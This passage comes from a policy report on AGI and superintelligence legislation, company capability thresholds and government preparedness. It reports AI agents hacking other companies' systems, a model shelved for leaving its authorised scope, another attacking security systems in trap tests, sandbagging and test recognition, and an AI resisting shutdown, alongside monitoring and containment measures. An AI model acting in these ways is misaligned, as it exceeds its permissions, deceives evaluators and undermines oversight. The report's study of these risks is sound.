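The later wording is narrower in both respects, but it is no easier to test. Suppose the domains were the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework, and the comparison group was its sample of adults. A system that scored just above the median on six faculties would exceed human performance in most domains, even if it did very badly on the other four. It would be illegal as a superintelligence, even though it would not meet most definitions of AGI. If the domains were instead occupations and the comparison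 group was experts, a system could do most of the world's office work very well and still be legal.

The bill's definition states no comparison group and lists no domains, and these gaps matter more because the penalties are severe. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit intellectual property. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate the ban, and they want the federal government to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. The definition is open to that challenge unless Congress or the new regulator supplies the missing details.

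Other parts of the bill rely less on comparing AI with people. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. These are specific enough to test separately, though "deceive humans" could describe many existing chatbots, depending on the bill's definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* adds that Casar singled out recursive self-improvement as a target.

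The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it defines by training compute. The Standard reports that the House version generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw, unless the bill makes an exception. The pause, which is the part of the bill with the most immediate effect, would therefore not require anyone to decide whether a system had surpassed human beings.

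Another bill in Congress also has a human standard. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text published by Congress. Its separate definition of artificial superintelligence includes superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills. In Britain, too, a bill seeks to ban superintelligent AI, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

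### The case for the ban and the objections

The sponsors' main argument is the risk of losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. They also cite the use of AI to create new viruses. All three companies had promised to halt or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but Sanders and Casar say none has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry regulates itself by its own tolerance for risk.

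Some people in the industry agree. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

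The best argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one might apply too late. If a system far beyond human ability could resist being shut down, a law has to stop its developer earlier, and the public at least understands human level as a threshold. The incidents that the sponsors cite give this argument less support. The systems involved caused damage although nobody had shown that they exceeded people across most domains, so a rule against unauthorised hacking, or a duty to contain models during tests, would address those cases more directly than the ban.

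Some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause in the US without an international agreement, because competitors abroad could carry on. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American foreign policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Some allies also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

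Neither bill has become law. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans controlled both chambers when Sanders and Casar introduced the bills. Democrats won both in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the ban on the party's agenda from the first day.

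The bill is still far from becoming law. Bills expire with the old Congress in early January, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

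### When every AI system becomes "super intelligence"

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, the US government applied the term to AI in general. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, claims that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use.

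The order has little legal effect for now. It gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition includes spam filters, so the new term covers them too in federal documents. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no requirements on private companies and carries no penalty. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording.

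The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and changes to existing laws that mention artificial intelligence. These proposals could matter more, but only Congress can adopt them. If Congress replaced the current definition of AI with one limited to the most advanced systems, laws written for AI in general might stop covering the simpler software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. A broader definition would extend those laws to more software.

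Even without a new statute, "super intelligence" now has very different meanings. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns that the term could be confused with the one researchers use. Under the order, a federal report on "super intelligence" in hospitals could be about software that schedules appointments, while under the Sanders-Casar bill a person could go to prison for building "artificial superintelligence". Mondaq expects the new term to spread to federal solicitations and guidance, where it may diverge from state laws and international standards that still refer to AI. Companies that sign federal contracts would be wise to check which definition applies.

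The renaming could also broaden the ordinary meaning that courts give to an undefined term. If Americans get used to calling every chatbot super intelligence, a future law that restricts "superintelligence" without defining it could cover far more systems than lawmakers intended.

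## Can tests for specific dangerous capabilities replace AGI as the trigger?

The largest AI companies already have safety rules that don't depend on a definition of AGI or superintelligence. Under these rules, the companies commit to certain precautions once a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra under such a rule and restricted access to its most advanced hacking skills. Two days later Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but OpenAI announced no precaution that depended on whether AGI had arrived.

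### How an if-then rule works

An if-then commitment names an ability, a test for it, a safeguard, and what the company will stop doing if the safeguard is missing. In one version, quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, if a model "has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". The company delays the model's deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare the mitigations.

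OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule of this kind for biological and chemical weapons:

- *Ability.* The model gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
- *Test.* Automated evaluations give a quick indication. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can add expert testing or laboratory studies.
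- *Safeguard.* OpenAI trains the model to refuse, monitors how people use it, and protects it from theft.
- *Consequence.* OpenAI doesn't release the model until the safeguards are good enough.

People who disagree about whether a model is AGI can still agree on whether it gives a novice that kind of help. The rule also matches the precaution to the danger, whereas a company that decided its model was AGI would still have to work out what to protect against.

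Twelve companies have published frameworks of this type since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Reporting requirements in new laws increasingly refer to these frameworks, so initially voluntary promises are gaining some legal weight.

### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and must have safeguards before release. It is rated Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and must have safeguards during development as well.

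Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version covers the same areas and adds harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list five months earlier because the risks did not fit its criteria.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, according to its changelog. All three companies have a threshold for automated AI research but define it differently.

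| Company and version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024 |
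| Google DeepMind, September 2025: acceleration | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: automation | AI can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost |

If AI made a company's progress three times as fast as in any of these earlier periods, while people still led every project, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's first one, but not Google's second or OpenAI's Critical level. These thresholds are defined more specifically than AGI usually is, but companies wouldn't cross them all at the same time.

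They are also hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify in April that its threshold refers to the pace of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity, so the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would not be enough by itself to meet it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists another change to the threshold since the previous report. OpenAI calls its own measure of pace a "lagging indicator", so that measure could not serve as an early warning.

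Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold in 2026

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI rated a model Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as High if it can develop a working remote attack on a well-defended system using a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day"), or if it meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

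| Date in 2026 | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Stronger safeguards against misuse before release |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Isolated test environments, restricted network access, monitoring of all Astra agents, a pause on work that did not yet meet the new controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stays on hold |
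| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers at first; monitors can stop the released model during a task |

Experts already disagreed about the rating before August. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet OpenAI rated its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, only High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that a Critical rating might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The threshold's wording allows both readings because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they have to be.

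OpenAI based the August decision on preliminary evidence and tightened security before it had finished testing, as it explains in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule that applies when a company can't exclude a danger has the advantage of taking effect before there is proof. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

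According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

By September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Concerned that some answers had been in the training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials with experts, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These demonstrations are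 more convincing than the benchmark score because Astra did much of what the threshold describes.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It had slowed development considerably in August but continued some Astra training that met the new controls. A company that decides both when a model is Critical and when its safeguards are adequate can avoid ever stopping completely.

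### From what a model can do to what it does

OpenAI's next decision was about a model's conduct. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held the model back to meet its safety standards.

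A capability level could not have settled this case. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so Astra and a more capable successor would get the same rating. A model's ability to cause harm is also a poor guide to how often it will do so. OpenAI set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker and has the higher danger rating.

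OpenAI has since made model behaviour part of its routine checks. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. By November a model also needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies on isolation most heavily during the research stage, because it knows least about a model's behaviour then. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

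These checks are still part of an if-then rule. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the "if" is met, and the main question becomes whether the safeguards required by the "then" work. One of those safeguards is the model's own good behaviour.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Its 2025 policy allowed it to deploy or even store a model above a threshold only after the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

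The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its more ambitious plans are now public goals instead of binding commitments. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to doing so.

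Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had done less than it had hoped, and it could not provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

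That is a fair criticism of the old promise, because a company gains little credibility from a rule it expects to break. But the new policy offers the least protection when competitors are closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to hurry. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more careful than the rival.

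Anthropic did delay training later in the year, though no threshold required it to. HuffPost Greece reported on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident or specific concern had prompted it.

### A test score is not yet a danger

A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

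These percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differ by one person. In a secondary analysis pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a lot.

The trial is good evidence that those models did not make complex laboratory work easy for beginners, but much weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a three-in-ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

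Anthropic supported the trial but still considers the biological evidence ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. By the time a laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway when it is unsure, though it says the uncertainty weakens its case for asking other companies to do the same.

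Capability triggers work better in cybersecurity than in biology because a cybersecurity test can closely resemble a real attack. An evaluator can ask a model to break into a copy of a real system and see whether it succeeds. In biology, a correct answer is still far from a working weapon, and the most realistic test would be too dangerous to run.

### Can outsiders trust the tests?

A developer usually writes the test, runs it and interprets the result, and can revise the threshold afterwards. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 framework is clearly better than the previous one, but that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. It concludes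 that the framework is not much of a commitment.

The conflict of interest resembles the one in OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft, but critics can more easily check whether a specific threshold has been met. Wildeford could compare the Hugging Face attack with a published description of Critical, a comparison nobody could make with the Charter's "most economically valuable work".

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 10 per cent of the time. A test with one attempt would make it look unreliable, but an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

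OpenAI therefore treats any one test as a lower bound on ability. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available harness. This reduces the risk of underestimating the model but can't remove it, because somebody may build a better harness after release. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much difference a harness can make.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August risk report lists this as a limitation, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI has a category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, for example by hiding an ability. When OpenAI can't overcome this, its framework calls for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Astra's clean record in the traps is encouraging, but a model that recognised the traps would have produced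 the same record. Monitoring real use is a partial check, but it may find a problem only after the model has begun to act.

Outside audits are the best answer to the conflict of interest. Anthropic's rewritten policy in some circumstances requires outside experts with no major conflict of interest to review a nearly complete version of its risk reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, has been able to request such a review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But Anthropic said in February that its models at the time did not yet require one. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it decides that a model warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible".

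Letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor, and letting the auditor decide what to test, would address more of the problem. Two ways to arrange this are to embed evaluators in the companies and to require audits by law. But auditors would face the same scientific uncertainty as the companies, and could not have turned nine successes among 153 novices into a precise estimate of danger.

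### What a list of dangers leaves out

OpenAI adds an ability to its main list only if the harm it could cause meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. These conditions keep the list short, but by design they exclude slow harms that can be remedied.

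Labour displacement is the clearest example. Suppose Clerk, the hypothetical office system, became ten times cheaper and companies used it to replace millions of workers over several years. The loss of income could be enormous, but it would come gradually and governments could respond. Clerk might never cross one of OpenAI's thresholds.

| System | OpenAI's thresholds | AGI, if it means matching the median worker at most computer tasks |
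|---|---|---|
| A model that can only help experts design dangerous new viruses | Critical | No |
| Clerk at a tenth of its price | Probably none | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Not shown |

The virus model is the best argument for capability triggers, since a government that waited for AGI would do nothing about that model, but Clerk is the best reason not to rely on these triggers alone.

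Tests for specific capabilities would also miss the risk of concentrated power, because no single skill creates it. A government or company usually needs many people to carry out its plans, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to the press. If AI could do nearly all their work, the people in charge would depend on them much less. Measuring how much of an organisation's work AI can do would be more informative about this risk than testing for hacking or biology skills, and many definitions of AGI describe something close to that measure.

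A list of capabilities can also miss dangerous combinations. An extortion campaign might require a model to deceive an employee, break into a network and then work for weeks without instructions. A model could fall short of every threshold and still carry out the campaign. OpenAI recognises part of this problem and warns in its framework that hacking ability combined with long-range autonomy could let a model get around the safeguards against other risks. But it treats long-range autonomy only as a research category, with no High or Critical level.

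Anthropic said in its October roadmap that policies against dangerous releases may also need to address the pace of AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A company could prepare good safeguards for every model and still develop new models faster than society could adjust.

A trigger based on AGI would cover all these cases more naturally because it concerns general ability. But it would not indicate whether to protect workers, limit one company's power or isolate a model from the internet. It would also bring back the disputes over definitions that specific tests largely avoid.

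OpenAI proposed a general trigger on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability. The requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor how the models operate.

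OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The measure covers many subjects at once and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AGI.

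However, perplexity is a poor measure of what a complete system can do. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models to help establish a common measure, but it calculated the figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

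## What can governments prepare before the date is known?

A trigger is of little use unless the necessary laws, staff and plans already exist when a model meets it. Governments therefore have to decide how early to start preparing them. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

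The EU's AI Act ran into both problems. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. By then OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $100 billion a year.

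A government that proposed a comparable law in January 2027 and took equally long could enforce it from May 2032. The table compares that date with three of the forecasts discussed earlier, which use different definitions of AGI.

| Forecast | Median date | The law would be | Latest date to propose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 3 years 9 months late | April 2023 |
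| Middle: Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | 5 months early | June 2027 |
| Slow: FRI's experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | About 18 years early | Early 2045 |

A law that takes effect on the median forecast date for AGI has an even chance of being late. FRI's median expert gives AGI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039, so even a government that trusts the slow forecast would need to propose its law by about 2034 to keep the risk of being late to one in five. Narrower laws can take effect sooner. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. A similar act passed in January 2027 would take effect in about July 2028, just before the fast forecast's date.

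Governments can't count on a clear sign of when to hurry. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about AI that improves itself without people. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that signs of this may appear only after it has begun. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so officials may learn late what those models can do. AISI thinks progress could speed up considerably as early as 2027, but is very unsure. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, and much of the evidence comes from the companies' own estimates.

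If a measure takes longer to build than the warning lasts, governments have to start building it before people agree that AGI has arrived. The measures they need to start early depend on what could go wrong.

### Five security problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), a RAND vice president's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, divides the dangers of AGI into five problems. Mitre asks what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers from the top 1 per cent of the profession.

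- *Wonder weapons.* A country might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, such as an AI so good at finding flaws that its first cyberattack also disables the enemy's means of striking back. Rivals deter each other partly by threatening to retaliate, so the owner of such a weapon might be tempted to use it, and other countries would race to build their own.
- *Systemic shifts.* AGI could change what makes a country strong without producing any single decisive weapon. If it could locate submarines from faint signals in masses of sensor data, for example, a navy that relies on hiding would lose much of its power. Military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.
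- *Empowered non-experts.* AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a dangerous weapon to someone without training. Following the steps would still be hard, but AI agents may be able to do some of the work.
- *Artificial entities.* A system with enough autonomy could become an independent actor. If it pursued a goal that its designers did not intend, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not reach the goal once it was off.
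- *Instability.* Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI. One that expected a rival to get AGI first, and feared that the lead would be decisive, might build up its weapons or even attack before it had proof.

Because beliefs matter so much in the fifth problem, an exaggerated announcement of AGI could be dangerous even if the system were unremarkable. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) also reports Mitre's warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the first wonder weapon would probably increase instability. Giving allied armies wide access to a model would help them adopt it, but would also create more opportunities to steal it.

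Some of these problems arise before AGI. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, although nobody had established that they were AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether or not a company crosses it soon.

Officials can practise for these problems without knowing the date. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face a crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion of what the crisis means for the United States. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, though they can't show how likely a crisis is.

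### Planning for several economies

Economists have a similar method. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, starts from two views of the human mind. If people can master ever more complex tasks without limit, they can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the simpler tasks. If human ability has an upper limit, machines may eventually reach it, and displaced workers would have nowhere to move. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, turns these views into three scenarios and gives each a probability above 10 per cent:

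- business as usual, in which workers move to new and on average more productive jobs
- AGI within 20 years, or by the end of 2043
- AGI within five years, or by the end of 2028.

AGI in these scenarios can do *all* human work tasks, a much stricter requirement than doing most of them. In Korinek's model, wages rise at first in every scenario, because machines make workers more productive while many tasks still need a person. Wages then collapse close to AGI, so rising wages are poor evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and a machine becomes able to do the whole job for $5. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than $5, and the accountant can't earn more in another occupation if machines can do that work just as cheaply. Output grows faster as wages fall, because firms can add machines more quickly than a country can add workers.

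The gains and the losses have the same cause, so Korinek argues that governments should be able to use some of the extra output to compensate workers. He treats the model as an illustration, not a forecast. Chip shortages or regulation could slow the change, and people may always want human priests and judges. Slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) show that by October 2024 he had shortened the fast scenario to three to five years.

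*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which about 50 International Monetary Fund staff and outside experts compared two futures. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and only the speed of adoption differs. When adoption is slow, licences and unions protect older workers, while younger ones are more likely to lose their jobs. When it is fast, so many people lose their incomes that loan defaults could put pressure on banks.

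Governments could lose tax revenue in both futures just as more people needed help. Imagine a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30 per cent and 40 is profits and other capital income taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If wages fall to 40 and capital income rises to 60, it collects 12 + 9 = 21, an eighth less. National income would have to grow by about 14 per cent to make up the difference. Unemployment insurance that depends on work record could also exclude young people who never found a job.

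Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to plan for any single future and that policies should work reasonably well in many of them. For example, retraining might not help workers in the fast future, because the occupations they train for may be shrinking too.

### Which measures are worth having anyway?

A measure whose everyday benefits cover its cost is worth having whatever the forecast, but the value of one that helps only when AGI arrives depends on how likely that is. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year, would save $50 billion if it were in place when AGI arrived, and has no other benefit. It is worth the money if the chance of AGI in a given year is above 2 per cent. If each forecast's probability is spread evenly over the years it covers, the forecast of FRI's experts gives about 1.7 per cent a year until 2039, while the harder Metaculus question gives about 11 per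 cent a year until October 2032. A government would therefore buy the measure now if it trusted the Metaculus forecast, but would wait if it trusted FRI's experts.

The lead times and verdicts below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost if AGI comes late or never | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | Months, then regular exercises | Low | Worth having on every forecast |
| Whistleblower protection | One to two years | Low | Worth having on every forecast |
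| Incident reporting | One to two years | Low: staff time and some needless reports | Worth having on every forecast |
| State testing capacity | About two years | Moderate: salaries and computing | Worth having on every forecast |
| Security of model weights | Months for basic protection, years against the best state hackers | Moderate to very high | Basic protection on every forecast; the highest level is a bet |
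| Tax and income support | Several years | Low for preparation, enormous for large payments | Preparation is a cheap bet; large payments can wait |

Emergency plans and incident reports are useful because AI systems already cause incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Resilience measures, such as a plan to keep benefit payments going during an attack, also help when the attacker is a person.

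Whistleblower protection matters most while companies keep their strongest models to themselves, because employees may be the only people who know about a danger. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

Testing takes time to set up because a government has to recruit specialists and develop its own methods. The UK's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023, and its first public report on trends in AI drew on two years of testing, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could get round the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.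 Developers can use such findings to fix their models whether or not AGI ever arrives.

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Basic protection is worth having now because Astra is already dangerous enough for OpenAI to restrict its hacking skills. RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers impossible at present, and years of work on it would be hard to justify if models stopped improving. That work is still a strong bet because nobody can take back stolen weights.

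Income support is the clearest bet, but a government can start it at a small fraction of the full cost. Korinek suggests a small basic income that the government could increase when necessary. In a country with 50 million adults, paying each $10 a month would cost $6 billion a year, and paying each $1,000 a month would cost $600 billion. The small payment would do little for living standards, but it would create the register and payment system needed for the larger one. A country whose tax office can already pay everyone might instead keep its register up to date and save the $6 billion.

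### The United States

The US law that deals most directly with preparation for AGI is section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It told the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, as the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) shows. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and it must meet at least once every three months. Its main tasks are to

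- write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
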